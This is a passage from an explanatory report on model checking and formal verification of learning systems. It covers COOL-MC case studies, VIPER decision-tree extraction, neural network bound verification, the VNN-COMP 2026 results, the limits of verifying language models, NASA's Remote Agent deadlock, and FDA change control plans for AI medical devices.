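| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.78 s | Negligible | Never runs out of fuel |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s | Expected time to a collision: 471 |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s | Expected time to a collision: 546 |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | Failed | None |

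Even the best policy on this Frozen Lake map falls into a hole with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, so the result does not indicate a fault.

Fixing the policy helps most when the policy keeps the agent away from most of the states, as in the taxi task. In the collision task, fixing the policy removed few states but about three quarters of the transitions. This reduction let Storm check the 10 × 10 grid, whose full model had exhausted the laptop's memory. Building the chain took most of the time.

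In a case study also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network that decides each year how to maintain three bridges. The network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. Each bridge has a condition between 0 (failed) and 9 (excellent), and the network can do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace the bridge. Its budget refills every four years. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain under the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds.

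Under the network's policy, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20-year plan was 3.55%, although a policy with no risk exists. Gross then gave the network a false date so that it always acted as if the plan were in its last four years, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Gross concluded that the network had learned to neglect maintenance near the end of the plan because a failure after year 20 would not reduce its reward.

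The network's output also depended too little on the condition of bridge 3. In states where only that bridge was in poor condition, its condition ranked sixth among the network's seven inputs by influence on the output.

These findings are useful because neither fault would show up in the total reward. But most of the model's deterioration rates are invented, so the percentages don't apply to real bridges. The 7.5% also doesn't measure the risk in the plan's last four years, because the network received false dates throughout. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to sepsis treatment, and a third paper, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies it to ordering blood platelets.

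### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree selects an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the fuel level is below 3. Each path through the tree covers a region of states, so a checker can handle the region with one rule instead of querying every state in it. This can make larger environments manageable, including those with continuous states.

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a tree to imitate a network. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives an account of the steps:

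1. Let the latest tree act in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round, the network acts instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the examples, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
5. Train a new tree on this set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the best tree.

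The weight of a state s in step 4 is

V(s) − minimum of Q(s, a) over all actions a,

where V(s) is the value of following the network from s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following the network afterwards. On the icy floor, let the value be the probability of reaching the goal, and let the network choose left in cell 2. V is then 1 in every cell except the hole. In cell 2, any other action has a one-in-three chance of leading into the hole, so its value is 2/3 and the cell's weight is 1/3. In cells 1, 4 and 5, a single wrong action does no lasting harm, so their weight is 0. If each step also carried a small cost, these cells would get small weights too, and the tree would learn to reach the goal as well as to avoid the hole.

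*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method but still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

A proof about the tree covers the agent only if the agent runs the tree. Suppose the tree and the network agree in three of the four cells, but in cell 2 the tree chooses left and the network chooses down. An agent following the tree never falls into the hole, while one following the network falls in half the time. Designers who deploy the network can use the tree to explain its behaviour, but they can't transfer the proof. If they deploy the tree instead, the proof applies, but the agent may perform worse. When the network continues to learn, they also have to extract and check a new tree before the agent can benefit from what the network has learned.

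### Bounding the network over whole regions

The other way round the size limit keeps the network and computes bounds on its outputs for all the inputs in a region. Consider a tiny network with one input x and the output

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output must stay above 0 whenever x is between 1 and 3. The first term then lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y must lie between −1 and 3. This proves nothing, although the true output is exactly 1 throughout the region. The bounds are loose because they ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

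A verifier can split the region and try again, a procedure called branch and bound. Splitting it into halves gives bounds of 0 to 2, which are still too loose, but quarters give 0.5 to 1.5 and complete the proof. A verifier can also keep the bounds as formulas in x, which here gives x − (x − 1) = 1 without splitting. The best current verifiers combine the two methods, but large networks may need far more splits than time allows.

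To extend bounds on single decisions to sequences of decisions, a program can divide the states into boxes, then compute which actions the network might choose in each box and which boxes each action could lead to. If the bounds leave two actions possible, the model includes both, which makes it a Markov decision process. The highest failure probability in this model is an upper limit on the real system's failure probability, though it may be much too high if the boxes are large. MOSAIC, a tool that *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) cites, builds models of this type and checks them with PRISM.

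Designers can also write the dynamics as extra layers of the network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check everything together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a set of control tasks of this type, called cersyve. Each task has a second network, a safety certificate, which marks some of the states as safe. The verifier must show two things about every state within fixed limits:

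- If the certificate marks the state as safe, the state satisfies the safety rule.
- If the certificate marks the state as safe, it also marks the next state as safe.

If both hold, an agent that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. The verifier checks only one step of the dynamics, without listing every state. But the proof depends on how well the extra layers represent the real dynamics. In a related task on the stability of a small drone, those layers are a network trained to approximate the drone's motion.

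### What further training does to a proof

Gordon's learners edit one cell of a table at a time, so the location of each change is known. Training a network usually adjusts many weights at once, and a single weight can affect the output in every state. A weight change can therefore invalidate any part of an earlier proof.

The policy changes only in states where a different action gets the highest score. Suppose the robot's network gives left a score of 2.1 and down a score of 2.0 in cell 2. A training step that swaps these scores may barely change the weights, but it raises the risk of falling in from 0 to 1/2. If a larger change to the weights leaves the highest-scoring action the same in every reachable state, the Markov chain stays the same and the old verdict still holds. A program can test whether any actions have changed by querying the new network in each state of the old chain. If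 one has, the program has to rebuild the chain from that state and check it again.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example of a policy that got better and less safe at the same time. A language model wrote the numerical weights of a small policy network directly, without the usual training. It first revised the weights to correct the network's actions in states where they differed from a set of optimal actions. The model checker then computed the probability of the required behaviour. If the network failed, the language model received this result with some sample states and edited the weights again.

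In one run, the first stage raised the network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the violation. All six runs with this requirement ended with a policy that satisfied it.

The second stage works like Gordon's loop, with a language model making the repairs. The results suggest that a checker's output can guide repairs to a network, though the networks and environments were small. They also show that a repaired network needs to be checked again even if it scores well on test cases.

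A network that acts through a shield can do without this check.

### Reusing parts of an earlier proof

A verifier can prepare for small weight changes. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and computes the outputs that weights in these intervals could produce. The result still applies after further training as long as the weights stay inside the intervals.

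In the tiny network above, suppose training can change the factor in front of the first term from 1 to any w between 0.9 and 1.1. For x between 1 and 3, the output is then

y = 1 + (w − 1)x,

which is always at least 0.7. The output stays above 0, so the network needs no new check. If w fell to 0.6, the output would be −0.2 at x = 3 and the property would fail. Wider intervals allow more training but give looser bounds, so the designers can only use intervals for which the verifier still finds a proof. This is the closest counterpart for networks to a safe learning operator.

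If the weights move outside the intervals, the verifier may still be able to reuse its earlier search. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), by Ugare and colleagues, does this for an updated network with the same architecture. Branch and bound produces a tree of splits, with the whole region at the top and the parts that completed the proof at the ends of the branches. The incremental verifier starts from a modified version of this tree instead of from the whole region. It also favours the kinds of split that worked best in the earlier proof. The method remains complete, so given enough time it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

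The proof for the tiny network needed seven sets of bounds: one for the whole region, two for the halves and four for the quarters. Starting from the quarters would have needed only four. In general, if every split makes two parts and the process ends with n unsplit regions, the tree has 2n − 1 regions in total. Skipping the regions that get split can therefore at most about halve the work if each region takes equally long, and any greater speed-up must come from better splits.

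More recent work reuses results between similar verification queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the leaves of the search tree and starts the next search from them, because each query differs only slightly from the one before. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of splits that the verifier has already ruled out, so later searches can skip them. This is sound when the earlier reasoning still applies, but after retraining, a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones. The verifier would have to confirm each stored result before using it.

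These methods save time on questions about a network's outputs. If the proof also depends on how those outputs affect the environment, the checker has to redo that part of the proof wherever the bounds have changed.

### What is within reach in 2026

The 2026 competition gives the best overview of what network verifiers can do. Each task consisted of a network, a property with a region of inputs, and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

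The 94% comes from tasks that researchers selected for a competition, so it does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new system. One set of tasks used six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The designers of that set had earlier run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about these classifiers, and it failed to decide 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it failed to decide 14% of the questions.

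The table gives the sizes of some of the competition's networks and the largest environment that COOL-MC handled in 2022. The competition tools did not necessarily solve every task of each type.

| What the proof would cover | Size of the network | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every reachable state of a finite environment | Any, if queries are fast enough | About 1.8 million states on a laptop |
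| Every state of a control task within fixed limits | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 state variables |
| Single decisions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, over ranges of inputs | 13,000 parameters | 5 inputs |
| Small changes to a given image, for a convolutional network | Up to 138 million parameters | Up to about 150,000 inputs |
| Small changes to a given image, for a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 inputs |

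The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters recognises objects in photographs, and some of its tasks changed only one pixel of one image. The control networks are thousands of times smaller, but the proof has to cover every state within the limits. Difficulty also depends on architecture. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are hard to verify, so the transformer tasks used networks with only two or three layers.

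Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool with a bug accounted for 955 of these cases, and the winning tool accounted for one. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run a network. If an output is very close to the limit, the verdict can depend on how the software running the network rounds.

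### Why a general-purpose language model has no comparable proof

A language model can be model checked in a small environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended COOL-MC to let a language model choose the actions. The program describes the current state in a prompt, asks for an action, and reads it from the answer. In Frozen Lake, the prompt contains the rules and the robot's position, so a few prompts cover every state.

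The experiments used language models that run on a local computer, including the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer. The language models generally did worse than networks trained for the task. Each verdict covers only one wording of the prompt, one seed and a model with no memory of earlier steps. A user who phrased the task differently could get different behaviour.

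A general-purpose assistant can receive almost any text, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has 50,257 different tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that only queries the model would have to try all of them to prove that none makes the model break a rule. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a restricted set of inputs with a structure the verifier can use, such as a formal grammar.

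A verifier that uses the weights can cover many inputs at once, but so far only in very small regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. Such a region may contain no other sentence. The method also multiplies its computed error margin by a safety factor. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but at one radius it certified 40% of cases, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Because the evidence for the safety factor comes from sampling, the certificates are weaker than a proof.

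*BEAVER* (2025) claims that sound verification is "both possible and practical" for a language model's output distribution, though it acknowledges that sound verification of language models has a reputation for being infeasible. The method computes how likely the model is to satisfy a property across all its possible answers, including rare ones that sampling would probably miss.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* treats text generation as a Markov chain in which each partial text is a state and the model's next-token probabilities are the transition probabilities. The method drops branches whose probability is below a threshold and calculates how much error this could cause. If the explored branches that violate the property have a total probability of 0.01 and the dropped branches have a total probability of 0.02, the true probability of a violation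 is between 0.01 and 0.03.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Each prompt has its own output distribution, so a bound for one prompt doesn't apply to another. Researchers can repeat the calculation for a chosen set of prompts, but the exponential growth returns if they want a guarantee for every prompt. The optimistic results are good evidence that precise statements about selected prompts are possible, but they don't contradict the argument that checking every prompt by querying the model is infeasible.

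An agent built on a language model is even harder to verify, because it also uses tools, keeps a memory and responds to people. A proof about the whole system would need a model of all these parts and a precise property to prove, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" that covers every conversation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for such agents, reports substantial progress on monitoring their actions and checking planned workflows before they run. The open problems it lists include scalability and translating requirements from ordinary language into formal properties.

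## What does model checking offer compared with manual verification?

Engineers depend on manual verification when a system has no usable model or no precise property. They review designs and code, devise tests, read logs and guide proofs. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys the autonomy software of several NASA missions, from a probe in 1999 to the Mars rover Perseverance. On every mission, reviews and tests took up most of the verification effort. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods the teams used were static analysers, which look for faults in source code without running it.

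Even careful manual work leaves errors. Chien cites estimates of how many defects remain in software after release: about 0.1 per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's avionics, about 0.2 for leading software companies, and 1.4 in a broader survey. Perseverance's onboard planner has about 56,000 lines, so it would contain five or six defects at the shuttle's rate and 78 at the survey's rate. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from different kinds of software.

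### Coverage, expertise and evidence

Menzies and Pecheur rank five methods by the strength of their verdicts, from weakest to strongest: testing, run-time monitoring, static analysis, model checking and theorem proving. Methods with stronger verdicts generally require more expertise, with exceptions. Static analysis, for example, is in the middle of the ranking, but a NASA experiment found that people may need a deep understanding of its algorithms to use it well.

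The table compares model checking with four kinds of manual verification.

| Method | What it covers | Expertise | Work after a change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code review | Whatever the reviewers read and think of | Knowledge of the system and its purpose | Read the change and everything it might affect | The reviewers' findings |
| Hand-designed tests | The chosen runs | Knowledge of the system | Rerun the tests and revise those that no longer fit | Results for those runs |
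| Log inspection | The runs that took place | Knowledge of correct behaviour | Read new logs | Errors found in those runs |
| Guided proof | Every behaviour of the design, even with infinitely many states | Specialists in proof | Repair the proof wherever the change breaks it | A proof that software has checked |
| Model checking | Every reachable state of a finite model | Knowledge of both the system and the checker | Update the model and run the checker | A verdict, with a counterexample if the property fails |

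Tests are weakest on programs whose parts run concurrently. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that such a program can react differently to the same input depending on which part runs first, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on another. A model checker controls the order and tries every possible order, but it cannot find faults in details that the model leaves out, such as a mismatch between two real interfaces. Pecheur therefore recommends using model checking early to find concurrency errors, then testing the finished software to find the rest.

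Software can do some of the manual work without a model. Tests of NASA's Remote Agent produced long message logs, which experts had to search for errors. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory loaded about 60 logs into a database and turned the mission's rules into queries. Each query took around two minutes, and Pecheur reports that the method was much easier to set up than a typical model check. The logs satisfied every rule, but this result covered only the recorded runs.

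Developers can also use guided proof for one part of a system and model checking for another. Pecheur suggests this for systems like Remote Agent, in which a general reasoning program uses a model of the spacecraft. The reasoning program is complex but rarely changes, so specialists can prove it correct once. The spacecraft model is simpler and differs between applications, so its developers can check it with a model checker. A similar division might suit a learning system if its learning algorithm stays fixed while its plans change.

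### The three costs of model checking

Menzies and Pecheur divide the cost of model checking into three parts. The writing cost is the work of writing the model and the properties in a form the checker accepts. The running cost is the computation needed for every run of the search. The re-writing cost is the work of changing the model or the properties until the search finishes and gives a useful answer.

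Writing the model and the properties to check is expensive because it requires knowledge of both the program and the checker. The program's designers would have to learn the checker's language, while verification specialists have to work out what the program does. Expressing a property in temporal logic can require doctoral-level training in mathematics.

Running the checker takes little human effort, but if a model is too large to check in the available time or memory, someone has to do the work of rewriting it in a simpler form.

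A translator can reduce the work of writing models, but somebody has to build it. NASA's first version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into Spin's language, took eight months to develop. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, lists several programs the developers then used it on, including a game server and a NASA protocol for transferring files from satellites. The work of building a translator can therefore save effort on many projects, as well as on many changes to one project.

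### Spreading the cost over many changes

Suppose writing the model takes W days of human work. Each later change takes r days of people's time to run the check and an average of u days to rewrite the model. After n changes, the total is

W + n(r + u).

If people instead review each change by hand in m days, the total is nm. Model checking takes less work once

n > W / (m − r − u),

provided that m is greater than r + u. Otherwise it never catches up.

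For Remote Agent, writing the first model took 12 person-weeks, or 60 working days. The table shows the total human work in days under three assumptions about rewriting, assuming also that a manual review takes two days per change and that running the checker takes no human time.

| Changes | Manual review | No rewriting by hand | One day of rewriting per change | A new model for one change in 20 |
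|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 300 | 600 | 60 | 360 | 960 |

If a program updates the model, model checking saves enough time to make up for the initial work after 30 changes. If a person spends a day on each update, this takes 60 changes. If one change in 20 requires a completely new model, rewriting takes an average of three days per change, so model checking always takes longer than the two-day manual review. With these figures, model checking saves no time if more than one change in 30 needs a new model.

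Checking a new property can also require a new model. The first Remote Agent model described how tasks locked and released shared resources and left out most other details. An engineer could check another property of the locks with little extra work, but would need a different model to check a property about power consumption.

Gordon's agents are close to the best case for model checking because their plans are already models and each learning step is a small edit. The comparison is less favourable to model checking for a program in an ordinary programming language if people have to translate every change into a model. It also covers only the amount of work. A two-day review and an exhaustive search produce different evidence, so a project might want both even when one takes less work.

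### Errors found before flight

Remote Agent shows what model checking, testing and inspection each contributed on a real project. Its Executive component carried out plans by running many tasks at once. These tasks could conflict. For example, one might try to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. A task therefore had to lock the condition it needed, such as "the camera is on", in a shared table. Another program, the daemon, waited for a change and then compared the table with the state of the spacecraft. If a locked condition no longer held, the tasks that depended on it had to stop.

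In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues checked the core of the Executive with Spin. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model and checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

The second is a response property, like P2 in the rover example. The search found five problems. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and one was harmless but made the program run some code twice.

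One counterexample involved the daemon:

1. The daemon compares the table with the state of the spacecraft and finds no conflict.
2. It checks a counter of recent events, sees that nothing new has happened, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition stops holding and the counter goes up.
4. The daemon falls asleep without noticing, so the affected tasks continue.

The fault is the gap between checking the counter and going to sleep. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting both steps in a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

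Building the model took 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, twice the work that Menzies and Pecheur report. Checking it took about a week. Individual searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds, so running them was a tiny part of the work. The programmers said they would probably not have found the errors without model checking.

### The deadlock in flight

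The 1997 check was a study of the method, and the formal approval of Remote Agent relied on conventional testing. Over 18 months, testers found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs, mostly on simpler simulators that ran faster than the real hardware. More than 300 hours of testing on a faithful copy of the flight system did not reveal the fault that later stopped the experiment.

Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by seven the next morning, when the ground team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This deadlock had the same cause as the daemon's error. One task had checked for new events and found none, and the other sent its signal after that check but just before the first task went to sleep.

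The ground team collected data from the spacecraft, stopped the experiment and found the source of the problem by late afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it properly and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. Remote Agent ran again on the Friday with a new six-hour scenario and completed its remaining objectives. In one of the simulated faults it handled, described in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a thruster would not switch on and Remote Agent compensated by using a different set of thrusters.

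The same kind of error reached space because the 1997 team had never checked this part of the program. Their task was to evaluate the method, and they lacked the resources to model the whole Executive. Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, so even checking the whole program then would not have prevented the deadlock, but checking it again after the later changes might have.

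### The weekend experiment

Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their methods could have found the deadlock. They received the source code on the Friday and gave themselves until the engineers returned on Monday. They were not told where the error was, but they knew the failure involved an exchange of signals between the Executive and the planner.

One group inspected the code, selected about 700 suspicious lines, and gave them to a second group on Saturday afternoon without pointing out the suspected error. The second group spent most of its time trying to understand the code and built a small Java model. By Sunday morning, the model checker had found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

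| Work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before flight | 18 months | 100 to 200 bugs, but not the deadlock |
| Building the 1997 model | 12 person-weeks | A 500-line model of the Executive's core |
| Checking the 1997 model | About a week | Five problems, including the same kind of error |
| Diagnosis after the failure | Less than a day | The source of the deadlock |
| Weekend inspection | About a day | About 700 suspicious lines |
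| Weekend modelling and checking | Less than a day | Confirmation of the deadlock |

People made the weekend's search manageable. They inspected the code and narrowed the problem first, so reducing the selected code to a small model took only about two hours. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, which gave the inspectors an advantage most reviewers would lack. The checker then produced a definite sequence of events where the inspectors had only a suspicion.

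This is strong evidence that model checking can find concurrency errors that extensive testing misses. The 1997 result is more convincing because the team found those errors before anyone knew of a failure. The weekend experiment is weaker evidence that a checker could have found the deadlock in the whole program, since the group knew roughly what to look for. Once the failure had happened, the ground team diagnosed it quickly without a model checker.

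Remote Agent was autonomous but did not learn. It made and revised plans while flying, following programs and models that people had written. The case therefore supports using a model checker on complex autonomous software, but it did not involve repeatedly checking a system that rewrites itself.

### Choosing the property

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. A model checker can only do verification. If the requirement is wrong, the checker can correctly report that a useless or dangerous system meets it.

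The rovers had this problem after L deleted its transmit action. P1 and P2 still held, but rover I never delivered again. A reviewer who knows the mission's purpose would notice this and look for a property to rule it out. The table gives three candidate properties and the results of checking them on the plans.

| Property | Original plans | After L stops transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| I delivers infinitely often | Fails | Fails |
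| If L transmits infinitely often, I delivers infinitely often | Holds | Holds |
| It always remains possible for I to deliver | Holds | Fails |

The original plans fail the first candidate because they include runs in which L always pauses instead of transmitting. The second candidate excludes such runs, but the damaged system also passes it, because a machine that never transmits does not meet the condition and so its runs are excluded too. Only the third distinguishes the original plans from the damaged system. A checker can produce all six verdicts, but a person has to decide which behaviour the mission needs.

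Writing down the right requirement is also difficult. Menzies and Pecheur give the example of a lift whose door must open at most twice between two floors. In linear temporal logic, this takes a formula with eight nested "until" and "or" operators before its last clause. That clause should require the door to stay closed after the second opening until the lift arrives. In their preprint, it has "or" where it needs "until", so the door only has to be closed at one moment. As a result, every lift satisfies the formula and would pass a model checker, however often its door opens.

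Ready-made patterns make mistakes in formulas less likely. An engineer chooses a pattern such as "at most two times between Q and R", and a program produces the formula. Checking a deliberately faulty system also helps. A lift whose door opens three times should fail, and if it passes, the formula or the model is wrong.

Reviewers can also find dangers that nobody has yet written as properties to check. Before NASA put the Autonomous Sciencecraft planning software on the satellite Earth Observing One, a safety review examined more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the spacecraft. The software then ran the satellite for over a dozen years. Chien reports that most anomalies in that time came from how the parts of the system fitted together, not from basic programming errors. A checker might have found some of these problems, but only if someone had modeled the relevant parts and known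 which properties to check.

### Judging the model and the environment

When a check fails, people can follow the counterexample in the real program to find out whether the program or the model is wrong. A successful check provides no comparable evidence. Pecheur points out that a property may hold for a system with four components and fail with five, so checking a model with four proves nothing about the larger system. For this reason, some researchers regard model checking mainly as a way to find errors.

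The Remote Agent models show the judgement involved in simplifying a program. The weekend model replaced an unbounded counter with one that counted 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0, which kept the number of states small. But in a program where three events could arrive between two readings, such a counter would return to its old value, and a task could miss them. Havelund and colleagues had not proved that their simplification preserved the program's errors.

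They later built a tool that automatically replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". The tool used a logic solver to ensure that the simplified program covered the original's behaviour. People still had to suggest which statements to keep, and a poor choice could make the model too rough to prove the property.

Chien classes translating a program by hand as an informal method, even if a formal check follows. On that view, the 1997 work was partly manual verification, and its guarantee depended on how well people had read the code. The same would be true if someone had to translate a system's new behaviour after a learning step.

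The environment is harder to judge because no model of it can be exact. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose checking an agent's choices instead of their effects in the world. They divide an autonomous system into three layers. For an unmanned aircraft, these could be a program that chooses the destination, an autopilot that flies there, and the aircraft itself. They would model check the program, analyse and simulate the autopilot, and test the aircraft in the real world.

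Engineers might use a model checker to verify that an agent never chooses a route it believes to be unsafe. The checker assumes that the agent could receive any information from its environment, so the result does not depend on a detailed model of weather or traffic. Engineers then use separate assumptions about the environment to argue that the whole system is safe. They update the agent's model and repeat the check if the agent changes, and revise the separate argument if they learn something new about the environment.

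Checking a property about an agent's beliefs reduces the work after some changes but weakens the guarantee. The agent can satisfy the property and still fly into danger because its information is wrong, so people have to decide whether its sensors are reliable enough for the property to be meaningful. The method suits agents with explicit goals and beliefs, which are easier to inspect than a neural network's reasons for acting.

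### Deciding what to do after a failure

Engineers still have to decide how to respond to a counterexample. They can correct the program, restrict its use, reject the latest change, or accept a small risk. The managers of Deep Space 1 had a correction but chose a shorter run with the known error, because the correction could have introduced a new fault.

An agent can make some of these decisions by following a rule, such as rejecting every change that fails a check. But if its old plan no longer works, as when L's transmitter breaks, it needs a fallback its designers have prepared. Someone also has to judge whether losing part of the mission is acceptable.

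The need for specialist knowledge limits how much of the remaining work teams can hand over. NASA used Spin to check critical parts of the Mars rover Curiosity's software, but Chien notes that world-class experts did this analysis. Chien still expects formal methods to become essential, because manual work grows too quickly as systems become more complex. For a learning system, it is more practical for experts to prepare the translator, the properties and the fallback before release, and for the checker to apply them after each change.

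### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators have to decide which changes need a new review and which the manufacturer can make on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can include a plan in its marketing application that describes future changes to a device's AI software. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

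The FDA first issued the guidance in final form in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes the three parts of a plan in the 2024 version:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects.

According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), this may be particularly useful for devices that their designers expect to change over time.

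A change control plan resembles checking a family of versions before release, since the manufacturer has to foresee the changes and get them approved in advance. It also resembles a safe learning operator, because some later changes need no new approval. But unlike the operator, which comes with a mathematical proof, the plan relies on the FDA's judgement, and the manufacturer still has to validate each change by the method it described.

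A model checker could do part of the verification. Suppose an insulin pump could adjust its dosing rules within fixed limits. The manufacturer could list the permitted adjustments, specify a property such as "the pump never exceeds the maximum dose", and run the checker on every new set of rules. Doctors would still have to decide the maximum dose, and tests would have to show that the model represented the pump and the patient well enough.

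The guidance also provides for changes that the manufacturer did not foresee. Brown and Szewczyk note that it explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The guidance is advisory. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".
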